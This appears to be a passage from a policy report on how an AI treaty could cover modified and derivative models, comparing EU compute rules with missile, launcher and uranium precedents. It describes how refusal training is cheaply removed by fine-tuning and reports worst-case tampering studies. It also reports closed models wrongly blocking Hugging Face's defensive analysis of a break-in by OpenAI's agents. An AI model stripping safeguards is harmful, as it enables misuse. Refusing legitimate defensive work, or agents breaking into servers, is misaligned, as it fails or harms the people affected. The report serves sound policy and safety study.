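The European entries for small modifications are inferred from the Commission's reasoning about large ones. The Commission makes companies responsible for the large modifications they make because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how those would change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them in its own assessment. If a modification that uses little compute has a dangerous effect that nobody could have foreseen, the one-third rule requires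 neither the original provider nor the modifier to assess it.

SB 1047 would have made somebody responsible for every version of a model, but it would also have made developers responsible for what strangers did with their models. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a defence of an early draft, accepts this consequence and says that if somebody starts from a large Llama model, the safety of the result is Meta's problem. Such responsibility gives developers good reason to make safeguards harder to remove and to keep their weights private.

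Williams and colleagues argue that original developers can't predict every modification, and that modifiers may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks they create. They expect regulators will have to make original developers reduce the risks of later modification, and they would add duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This division would suit a treaty because inspectors can regularly visit a few large developers but could not visit thousands of modifiers.

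A treaty could not rely on the EU's trigger, which is putting a model on the market. A defence ministry that fine-tunes a model for its own use does not put it on the market, and the AI Act also exempts purely military uses.

### Compute as a measure of change

The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification changes the risk. For example, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 for under 200 dollars. At the chip speed and price above, 200 dollars buys about 1.4 × 10^20 operations. The original model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which implies about 8 × 10^23 operations. The researchers would have had to spend roughly 2,000 times as much to reach a third of that, yet fine-tuning on this small scale can remove most of a model's safeguards.

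Modifications that use little compute can also add abilities. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others, who measured each improvement by how much extra training compute would have raised a benchmark score equally. Most of the techniques they studied raised scores as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute, and many as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The European rule counts such a modification as less than 1%, though getting the same gain from ordinary training would have required at least 400% more compute. Better prompts and software that lets a model use tools may require no training, in which case they count as zero.

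Large modifications can be fairly harmless. Firm B might have trained on 4 trillion tokens of news and fiction in Indian languages, which would make the model much more useful in Chennai without necessarily making it better at cyberattacks. Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

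The European Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It uses compute because this single number combines the size of a model with the amount of training data, and companies can estimate it before training begins. Many firms, some of them small, have to work out whether the rules apply to them, so the Commission wanted simple conditions to check. It considered a complete list of relevant capabilities infeasible, but it may use benchmarks in future. Compute also suits a treaty because inspectors can compare a developer's claim with the number of chips in its data centre and the hours they ran.

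Wrongly including a harmless model is easier to correct than missing a dangerous one. A modifier above the limit must come forward and can then explain why its model is harmless, but one below it has no reason to tell the Commission anything, so a dangerous change that uses little compute may go unnoticed. The Commission could still act, since the one-third figure is only an indicator of significant change. But its FAQ says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass a third, and a small firm could fairly complain if officials held it responsible at 1%.

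### Other possible triggers

A regulator could test what the modified model can do. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of SB 1047 defined "hazardous capability" by harms such as mass casualties from biological weapons, or at least 500 million dollars of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition included abilities that would appear only after fine-tuning. Such a test measures what the public cares about, but it is slow and expensive, and a model that fails a dangerous task may succeed with better prompts. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, so regulators would have to restrict testing to descendants of the most capable ones.

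A trigger based on the removal of safeguards would be cheaper to test. A tester could put the same dangerous requests to the original and modified versions and count the refusals. This would catch the 200-dollar modification, but also people who accidentally weakened a model by training it on harmless data, and who might not learn of their duty until after they had released it. It would miss a modification that adds dangerous abilities and leaves the refusals intact.

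Purpose often matters in European product law. Under the guidance the Commission borrowed for its one-third rule, a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its original performance, purpose or type. Intended purpose also determines which AI systems count as high-risk. Mayer Brown reports that, under draft guidance of May 2026, a company that presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses is taken to intend them. This approach works for a firm that sells recruitment software and has to describe it to customers, but not for a group that fine-tunes a model in secret.

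In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", an assessment of the risks that a modification introduces or amplifies. They would also have the parties keep the base model, so that testers can run both it and the modified version to find out which one a harmful output comes from. They also want a database of models and modifications.

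A treaty could divide these duties in a similar way. The duty to guard the weights could apply to every derivative of a covered closed model, however small the change, as it did under the note in 4E091 on modified foreign weights. Modifiers would need a new safety assessment only if they passed a compute limit or if a quick test showed lost safeguards or new dangerous abilities. Compute alone would then no longer determine whether a modified model is regulated.

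### The open-source exemption

The European rules are lighter for open models. Their providers don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about either.

To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. The Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use, as the original LLaMA licence did, or that impose extra terms above a certain number of users. It accepts requirements to credit the developer and proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives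 for Open Source AI*, criticises the Act for not defining open-source AI systems precisely, which she thinks encourages "openish" releases. The Commission's criteria make the position clearer for models.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs are at about twice the European threshold, so a company that published such a model would have the same duties in Europe as if it had kept the weights private. The European approach therefore avoids most of the incentive to publish that 4E091 created, and a treaty could do the same without banning open release.

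European Union rules do little about what happens to an open model after its release. If a firm downloads an open model with systemic risk and modifies it using more than a third of the original's training compute, the firm becomes a provider with safety duties of its own. If it uses less, the duties stay with the original provider. The European Commission can order that provider to recall its model from the market, but the order wouldn't cover the modified copy.

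## Modified missiles, converted bombers and tracked uranium: how older treaties handled change and descent

The European Commission judges a modified model mainly by how much computing went into the change. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with modified missiles in the 1970s, but they measured the finished weapon. Later negotiators had to settle when a converted submarine tube or bomber stopped counting as a nuclear weapon. Countries that sell uranium worked out how their conditions could still apply to it after customers enriched it, used it in a reactor and mixed it with uranium from elsewhere.

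### The 5% test

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in Vienna in June 1979. Besides capping numbers, it was meant to slow the improvement of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the United States proposed a ban on all new types, the Soviet Union refused, and they agreed to allow one new type each. They therefore needed a way to tell a new missile from a modernised old one.

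Under the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, a missile was a new type if it differed from those flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in any one of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5%.

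Throw-weight is roughly the weight of a missile's payload: the warheads in their reentry vehicles, the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys. As an exception to the test, a state could remove warheads or decoys from an old missile, along with some propellant, without creating a new type, even if the weight fell by far more than 5%. The one permitted new type could change during early testing, but it had to stay within the same 5% limit after its 25th launch or its last launch before deployment, whichever came first.

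### The dispute over the SS-25

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, which it declared as its one new type under the treaty. Early the next year it began testing the SS-25, a single-warhead missile carried on a truck. The Soviet government told the United States when it started deploying the SS-25, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact* reported, but the two countries disagreed over whether the missile was a second new type. The Soviet news agency Tass, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, insisted that it was the SS-13, a 1960s design, modernised within the treaty's terms.

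The American arms control agency put the SS-25's throw-weight at 50% more than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference of 5%. The Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2PM*, a later summary of the dispute, gives the American figure as twice the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. If the true difference was 5% and the two errors were equal in proportion, the Americans would have had to put the SS-13 about 16% too low and the SS-25 about 20% too high.

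Outsiders could not easily rule this out, because the American figures were estimates. The Soviet Union didn't disclose its missiles' specifications, and the data base the two sides kept under SALT II recorded numbers of weapons. American analysts had to rely on observed test flights and telemetry, the performance data a missile radios to the ground during a test. Officials cited by the Washington Post said the Soviet Union encrypted much of that data, most heavily for the SS-25. SALT II forbade encryption only where it impeded verification, and American negotiators conceded that deciding when it did was a judgement call.

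The United States also had a fallback argument. SALT II banned tests of an existing type of single-warhead missile if its reentry vehicle weighed less than half the throw-weight, presumably to stop either side from testing a missile with one warhead when it had room for several. The Reagan administration made the argument in *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (February 1985) and repeated it that December in a White House directive of the same title. It held that the SS-25 was a prohibited second new type, and that even if it was an old type, as the Soviets claimed, it broke the 50% rule on American figures.

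A treaty on weights could use the same technique. A developer might claim that a heavily retrained model is only an update of one that inspectors have already assessed. A second rule could require any developer who makes this claim to show that the update has no dangerous ability that the assessed version lacked.

None of this settled the dispute. The US Senate had never ratified SALT II, and both governments were observing it only as a political commitment. By June 1986 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, counted 72 deployed SS-25s, and Reagan had cited Soviet violations in announcing that the United States would exceed the treaty's numerical limits. A precise threshold was of little help because the parties had never agreed on the measurements of the older missile. This problem is fairly easy to solve for AI models. The developer could deposit a sealed reference copy when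 it declares a model, and inspectors could compare later versions with that copy.

### What a 5% test would do to models

Suppose a treaty counted a modified model as new if its parameter count or file size differed from the original's by more than 5%. An inspector with access to the file could measure both exactly, whereas American analysts could never measure the SS-13 exactly. The table applies this test to Kimi K3.

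| Change to the model | Parameters | File size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that removes its refusals | same | same | old model |
| Storing each weight in half as many bits | same | about 50% smaller | new model |
| Dropping 64 of the 896 experts in each layer | about 7% fewer | about 7% smaller | new model |

A regulator would want nearly the opposite results. Compressed versions do roughly what the original does, but a version without refusals may help anyone with requests the original would refuse. SALT II's exception for reductions would fix the last two rows, since a smaller file, like a missile with fewer warheads, is seldom a new danger. It would not fix the first row, because fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their number.

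Comparing the values directly works no better. Anyone can reorder many of a neural network's units, along with their connections, without changing its outputs. A weight-by-weight comparison would show an enormous change in a model that behaves identically. Fine-tuning may move the weights very little and still remove a safeguard. Length and weight were useful measures for missiles because physics ties them to range and payload, but no comparably simple feature of a weights file is tied to what the model can do. The European one-third rule avoids this problem by measuring the effort that went into a modification, but it misses changes that take little effort.

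In December 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on procedures for measuring the neutrons that came out of a closed missile launch canister. An SS-25, with one warhead, gave a different pattern from an SS-20, with three, so inspectors could tell which missile was inside without opening the canister. Inspectors of models might similarly run an agreed test on the developer's own machines and see the result without seeing the weights.

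SALT II's rule for missile types also suits model weights better than its 5% test does. Once a state had tested a type of missile with several independently targeted warheads, every launcher for that type fell under a tighter limit, even if the state had also tested the type with one warhead, as the Soviet Union had done with its RS-18. An AI treaty could similarly treat every copy and derivative of a model as having the most dangerous ability that any version has shown. Inspectors would not have to test each one, and a developer that wanted lighter duties for a weakened version would have to prove that it was weaker.

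Under SALT II, a country could exclude an aircraft of a heavy bomber type from that category only if the aircraft had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that it could not do a bomber's job. The other side had to be able to check these features by its own means, such as satellites. The Soviet Union agreed to add such features to 31 Myasishchev bombers, then used as tankers, within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

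### Converted launchers under New START

New START, the Russian–American treaty in force from February 2011, dealt with conversion in more detail. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. Both sides had until 5 February 2018 to meet these limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* says the second limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve it could use to break out of the treaty. For the same reason, a limit on models would need to count stored weights as well as those in use.

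A state could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by eliminating it or converting it. Conversion meant making a launcher incapable of launching ballistic missiles, or a bomber incapable of using nuclear weapons. For submarine launch tubes, the treaty's protocol offered a choice of procedures, such as shrinking the tube until the state's smallest missile no longer fitted or removing equipment needed for a launch. The state had to do the work so that the other side could confirm the result, and had to give a demonstration if the method was ambiguous. Inspectors could return, within a quota of 18 inspections a year, to check that converted tubes were still unusable. The protocol did not require that conversions be irreversible or that the demonstration convince the other side.

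In 2014 the Pentagon planned to disable four missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all, and to convert 30 B-52 bombers to conventional use (The Moscow Times, 2014). These 86 conversions would bring the American total of missile launchers and bombers down to exactly 800. The Navy removed the gas generators that push a missile out of its tube and bolted the tube covers shut. Converting a bomber mostly meant removing the connections and equipment for arming a nuclear weapon.

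In a statement carried by TASS in February 2018, the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that the United States had stopped counting 56 Trident launchers and 41 B-52H bombers (11 more than in the 2014 plan) after altering them in a way that Russia could not confirm. Adding these 97 back to a total of 800 gives 897. Russia also disputed four silos that the United States no longer counted because it now called them "training silos". The United States answered that these were replicas that could not launch anything.

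Russia was right that a shipyard with a replacement gas generator could make one of the tubes usable again, and the United States does not appear to have denied it. But removing the generator was one of the procedures the protocol allowed, and Russia itself had reportedly pressed for simpler procedures after complaining about the cost of elimination under an earlier treaty. The United States held that reversibility did no harm because Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted.

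That reassurance depended on inspections, which stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) was still objecting to weapons that Washington "claimed to have converted", and Russia suspended the treaty that month. The United States then stopped sending data updates in March and notifications in June. It continued to eliminate missiles, and the State Department (2025) reported the disposal of six Minuteman III missiles and the first stages of eight Trident IIs during 2024, but no Russian inspectors were there to confirm it.

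New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia*, 2026). This left strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972, as the Federation of American Scientists points out in *The Aftermath*. No treaty now obliges the Navy to leave the gas generators out.

Under New START, the United States left the disputed tubes out of its total for years while the argument went on. SALT II had a safer default, because weapons stayed subject to its limits until a state dismantled or destroyed them, or removed them under procedures both sides had agreed on. An AI treaty could likewise keep a retrained model covered until an agreed body accepts the evidence that it has lost the ability in question.

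If a treaty exempted research models, developers would have a reason to call their models research models, which would probably lead to disputes like the one over training silos. SALT II exempted test and training launchers, but it barred either side from increasing their number by 15% or more. A research exemption for weights would need some kind of cap, and probably a rule against later deploying an exempt model.

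### Uranium that keeps its supplier's conditions

SALT II and New START dealt with missiles and bombers that stayed with their owners, whereas uranium passes from one owner to another, changes chemical form and can even become a different element. Australia exports it only for peaceful purposes and only to countries that have signed a bilateral nuclear cooperation agreement, according to ASNO, the Australian office that oversees these exports. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but they generally don't track which supplier it came from. The bilateral agreements add tracking by supplier.

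The conditions apply to "Australian obligated nuclear material", which the *Glossary* of Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, defines as Australian uranium and nuclear material "derived therefrom". The same conditions therefore apply to plutonium that forms when a reactor burns Australian uranium.

DFAT's *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, part of an annual report for 2000–01, describes the conditions a buyer accepts. The buyer has to use the material peacefully, protect it and keep detailed accounts of it. The buyer also needs Australia's consent before transferring the material to a third country, enriching it to 20% or more in uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), or reprocessing spent fuel to separate the plutonium. Australia had consented to reprocessing in advance under five of its agreements, including those with Japan and France. The agreements also provide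 for removing the material if the buyer breaks them.

A Japanese power company might have its Australian uranium converted to a gas in Canada, enriched in France, made into fuel in Japan and reprocessed in Britain. Along the way, plants routinely mix it with uranium from other mines, and nobody can tell the atoms apart afterwards. Two accounting principles deal with this:

- *Equivalence.* When Australian material loses its separate identity in a mixture, the operator designates an equal quantity of the same kind of material as Australian-obligated. It may not substitute something of lower quality, such as natural uranium for enriched.
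- *Proportionality.* If a certain fraction of the material going into a process was Australian-obligated, the same fraction of what comes out is too.

Officials quoted in the Australian Parliament's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compare this to a bank, where depositors expect to get back the right amount, not the same notes and coins.

### A blending example

Suppose an enrichment plant mixes 30 tonnes of Australian uranium with 70 tonnes from Kazakhstan. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235. The plant enriches the mixture to 4% and leaves depleted uranium with 0.25%. Since the uranium-235 going in must equal the amount coming out, the enriched product weighs 100 × (0.711 − 0.25) / (4 − 0.25), or about 12.3 tonnes. Suppose a reactor then uses all of it as fuel, and plutonium makes up 1% of the spent fuel. The table ignores small losses.

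| Material | Total | Australian-obligated share (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium going in | 100 t | 30 t |
| Enriched uranium | 12.3 t | 3.7 t |
| Depleted uranium | 87.7 t | 26.3 t |
| Plutonium in the spent fuel | 123 kg | 37 kg |

The operator may put the Australian label on any 3.7 tonnes of the enriched uranium, but it may not substitute depleted uranium. If the plant were in the United States, all 12.3 tonnes would also carry American conditions, because the United States attaches its own conditions to material it upgrades. The 3.7 tonnes would then carry both sets of conditions. DFAT calls this multi-labelling and describes it as common.

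Some critics object that atoms of Australian uranium could still end up in a military programme. DFAT answers that this would not increase the quantity or quality of the military material as long as an equal amount stays under safeguards. That reply depends on the total amount being fixed, since mixing thirty tonnes of Australian uranium with other uranium doesn't increase the number of reactors or bombs those thirty tonnes can support.

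### What weights could inherit from uranium

The phrase "derived therefrom" would be just as useful in a treaty on weights. It makes the conditions depend on descent, so no one has to decide whether the product is a new thing. The note on modified foreign weights in 4E091 worked in much the same way. Multi-labelling suggests a sensible rule for merged models, in which the duties attached to each parent could all apply to the merged model.

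Consent rights would also carry over to model weights. Australia asks to be consulted about a few steps that make the material more sensitive or transfer it to a new holder, but not about ordinary use. A state that licensed weights abroad could require consent for resale and for fine-tuning on subjects such as the genetics of dangerous viruses. Fine-tuning would be harder to police than enrichment, which instruments can measure, because the training records may be the only evidence of what data the modifier used.

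Requiring an agreement with each receiving country also closes a gap in the Chinese draft of 2026, which arises when a licensed customer in Brazil resells weights to Turkey. Under the Australian method, Brazil would have to ask permission before the weights moved to Turkey, and Turkey would already have accepted the conditions in its own agreement.

Proportional accounting is the part of uranium tracking that does not work for model weights. Suppose somebody merges two models by taking 30% of each weight from model A and 70% from model B. The result may keep nearly all of a dangerous ability that A had, or almost none of it, so applying 30% of the duties attached to A would be arbitrary. Merging also leaves A intact, whereas the enrichment plant used up its 30 tonnes of Australian uranium. A developer could merge A into ten models at 30% each and still have the original, so the shares of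 A would add up to 400%.

Accounting of this kind needs a quantity whose total stays the same or changes only by amounts that operators can calculate. In the nuclear fuel cycle, that quantity is mass. Australian officials compare buyers' reports with shipping documents and calculated losses, and a discrepancy shows that something is missing or that somebody has made a mistake. Copying a weights file creates no such discrepancy, because every earlier entry stays correct. A limit set as a fixed share also needs something to measure. The World Health Organization uses the length of the genome when it limits how much smallpox DNA a laboratory may hold. Lineage records for weights can show where a model came from but not how much of the original remains, so the duties on a derivative have to apply in full or not at all.

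### Elimination and deletion

Under START I, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START, eliminating a mobile missile included destroying its launch canister. The procedures, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required a crew to cut a one-piece canister roughly in half or cut at least 1.5 metres off each end. The inspection team's leader and an escort from the host country then confirmed in a written report that the inspection was complete. Once all the procedures were complete, the missile no longer counted under the treaty. The United States used simpler methods for some of the missiles it eliminated in 2024, launching them in tests or burning their motors on the ground.

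The table compares this with conversion and with what a developer could do to a model.

| Action | What is left | How to reverse it | Does one reversal restore every copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting up a missile | scrap | build another missile | no |
| Disabling a launch tube | a repairable tube | refit that tube | no |
| Deleting a weights file | possibly other copies | transfer a copy | yes |
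| Retraining a model to lose an ability | a new file, possibly the old one too | train it again, or use the old file | yes |

Restoring 56 launch tubes takes 56 repairs on 14 submarines, and the other side has some chance of noticing. But a model has to be restored only once, because the restored version can then be copied and run wherever there are enough chips.

Deletion can come closer to physical elimination with preparation. The developer could keep a model encrypted from the end of training, with the key inside a tamper-resistant device that never releases it. Destroying the device would make every encrypted copy useless, including backups unknown to inspectors. But chips need readable weights to run the model, so inspectors would have to be confident that no readable copy had ever left the machines. That is plausible for a model they had supervised since training, but very hard to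 establish for an older one.

Retraining is closer to bolting a missile tube shut. A developer can train a model until it no longer answers questions about nerve agents, for example, but testing its answers doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone from the weights or the model has only stopped using it. A demonstration like the one New START provided for would have to include more than such tests. Inspectors could try to train the ability back into a copy of the model at the developer's secured site, using an agreed number of chips and agreed data. If they failed, the other members would know that those chips and data were not enough with the methods available at the time. Better methods might succeed a year later, whereas a missile in pieces gets no easier to reassemble. The developer would also have to account for the original weights, which still have the ability.

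## Removing safety training: the argument for covering every derivative

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves it able to fulfil them. That is the main reason for wanting a treaty to cover every derivative of a model, however little it cost to make. The argument runs as follows:

1. Once weights are public, the only safeguards left are those in the weights.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can train those safeguards away for a tiny fraction of what the original cost.
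3. The resulting version keeps the original's abilities and no longer refuses dangerous requests.
4. A duty that covers only the original, or only costly modifications, therefore misses the most dangerous versions.

The evidence for the second and third steps is strong. The fourth step does not quite show that a treaty should cover every derivative, because a duty on a derivative is useful only if officials can find whoever made it.

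### What removal costs and what it achieves

The 200-dollar fine-tuning of Llama 2 in 2023 was an early sign of how cheaply safety training can be removed. OpenAI ran a much larger test in 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had skilled staff and at least a million dollars for computing. OpenAI retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and it still did about as well as before on general tests.

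The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two scored about the same. The cyber training made little difference, and the original model had never refused those tasks. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level on its risk scale at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss didn't reach that level either.

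Removing this model's refusals worked almost completely, but adding new abilities was expensive and had modest results. Wallace and colleagues caution that they may have underestimated what an attacker could do, because their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple.

Open models have become much more capable since. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it was probably the most capable open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated it that July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, but never refused during ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. CAISI did not test a version with the trained refusals removed, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

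Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

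These results complicate the argument. If K3 already attempts cyberattacks on request, a version without its safety training may be only slightly more dangerous in that field. Removing safety training matters more where the original model refuses, as the best American models usually do with sensitive biology questions.

Models with their refusals removed are easy to find. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", a common label for them. The figure counts labels, so it doesn't show how many of these models work well or how many are dangerous.

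### Safeguards that are harder to remove

Some researchers have tried to train safeguards that survive later fine-tuning, and they often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers get worse results, with even the best methods lasting only several hundred steps, or updates of the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

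Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start may work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats, about 8% of the main training set's documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but scored no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related biology.

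The researchers then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards had been added after their initial training. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading rival method, but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

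This attack was still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two chips, or around 100 dollars at 3 dollars per chip-hour, and used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training. The attacker in OpenAI's study could have spent 10,000 times as much. Casper and colleagues also concede that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they don't know whether finding suitable training data would delay an attacker for long.

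Filtering failed completely when the researchers gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, because the models could use it. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both hostile training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that somebody who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help. That argument is weaker for a complicated project, in which a model might combine many papers that a novice would struggle to understand.

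OpenAI had less success with filtering. It roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that cut. The weaker result may be because OpenAI only halved the datasets instead of removing them. From this and other studies, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can keep knowledge of a whole scientific field out of a model, but doesn't produce lasting refusals. It is also unclear whether filtering could remove the skills needed for cyberattacks without removing those needed for defence.

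Few developers have reported using or testing these methods. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. The developers of six mentioned filtering or otherwise curating data for safety, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported testing tampered versions. Some developers may have done more than they disclosed.

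### Whether one more open model adds risk

A model without safeguards adds less risk if people can already get an equally capable one elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests, some existing open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level, and they judged the added risk of releasing gpt-oss to be small. If anything, their comparison overstated that risk, because they gave hostile training only to gpt-oss and not to the competing models.

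A version of a small, old model without refusals adds very little when stronger models without refusals are free to download, which is a good reason to leave most derivatives alone. This reasoning doesn't apply to the first such version of the most capable open model, which is the derivative a treaty would most need to deal with.

If marginal risk were the only test, total risk could also rise slowly without limit. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores two points above the best open model available at the time, each adds little, but the best score rises by twenty points. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

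### The July 2026 letter

Many technology companies oppose restrictions on open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, sets out their case. It had 25 signatories that day (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined that weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), and the total had reached 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

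The signatories concede that developers can't control published weights and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They argue against prohibition because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and because open weights let many outsiders look for flaws. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, and that those models can also be stolen or misused. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

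CBS News reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to analyse a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they misclassified it as an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A rule against models that help with such work would have hindered the defender as well as attackers.

The signatories rely heavily on the comparison with open-source software, but it is weaker for safeguards. The operators of a web server want a flaw fixed because it exposes them to attack, whereas someone who wants help with a weapon has good reason to keep the version of a model with weak safeguards.

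Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He fears that a capable model might help someone produce a pandemic virus quickly, whereas building defences would take years. He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the tests would be effective only if China took part.

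Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or services to people who use open ones. Their positions are also closer than they appear. The signatories oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", but a test that applied only to the most capable models need not be either. OpenAI, which signed the letter, had voluntarily put gpt-oss through such a test a year earlier.

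### Three ways to write the duty

A treaty could put duties on everyone who makes a derivative, or only on the developer who first releases the weights. If only the developer has duties, the treaty could require the model to be assessed with its safeguards in place, or on the assumption that somebody will remove them. The table shows how each rule would treat three modified versions of a published model.

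| Modified version | Duty on every derivative | First release, safeguards counted | First release, safeguards assumed absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | covered, if officials can find the modifier | missed | already assessed |
| Dangerous ability added | covered, if officials can find the modifier | missed | missed, unless the assessors tried similar training |
| Retrained for hospital records | covered | no new duty | no new duty |

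Covering every derivative makes sense for closed weights, because the holders are few and known, and a company with a licensed copy should have to guard a version without refusals at least as carefully as the original. For published weights, the same rule would cover thousands of people, many of them anonymous, as well as a hospital that had accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. Members could instead require hosting sites to take down unsafe versions of the most capable models. That would deter casual users, but Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to identify models that break their rules. Anyone with the original could also remove the refusals again.

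A duty on the first release falls on a few known developers. It also makes compute thresholds for modification, like the European one-third rule, matter much less, because the assessment already accounts for changes that need little compute. Williams and colleagues favour such duties but warn that developers may respond by restricting harmless modifications, and that a regulator may have no power to intervene directly if the developer's precautions fail.

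Such an assessment should assume that safeguards are absent. Assessors would test a version without refusals and try to add dangerous abilities with an agreed budget, as OpenAI did. They would have to keep the resulting files on secured machines and destroy them afterwards, since a leak would release the kind of model the treaty is meant to control. They should also leave a safety margin, because better methods may later draw stronger abilities from the same weights. Anyone who modified the model would then need their own duties only if they added dangerous abilities beyond those the assessors had found.

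A drawback of this rule is that it would rate a carefully trained model no better than a careless one with the same abilities, so developers would get no credit for teaching a model to refuse. They could get credit for leaving dangerous knowledge out, if assessors tried to restore it and failed. That seems a reasonable thing to ask of a general-purpose model in biology. In cybersecurity, it could hold back the models that defenders most need, which is the signatories' best argument. Staged release, which Casper and colleagues discuss, might reduce the conflict. The developer could give vetted defenders access first and publish the weights after they had had time to fix the flaws the model finds, although the delay would help only until somebody else published an equally capable model.

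## Adapters, merged models and fragments: what counts as one model

A duty on the first release of a model works only if everyone agrees on what the developer has released. A developer may release a complete set of weights, a small adapter, an average of several older models or some of a model's layers, so a treaty needs to define what counts as one model. The models on Hugging Face give some idea of what officials would have to count.

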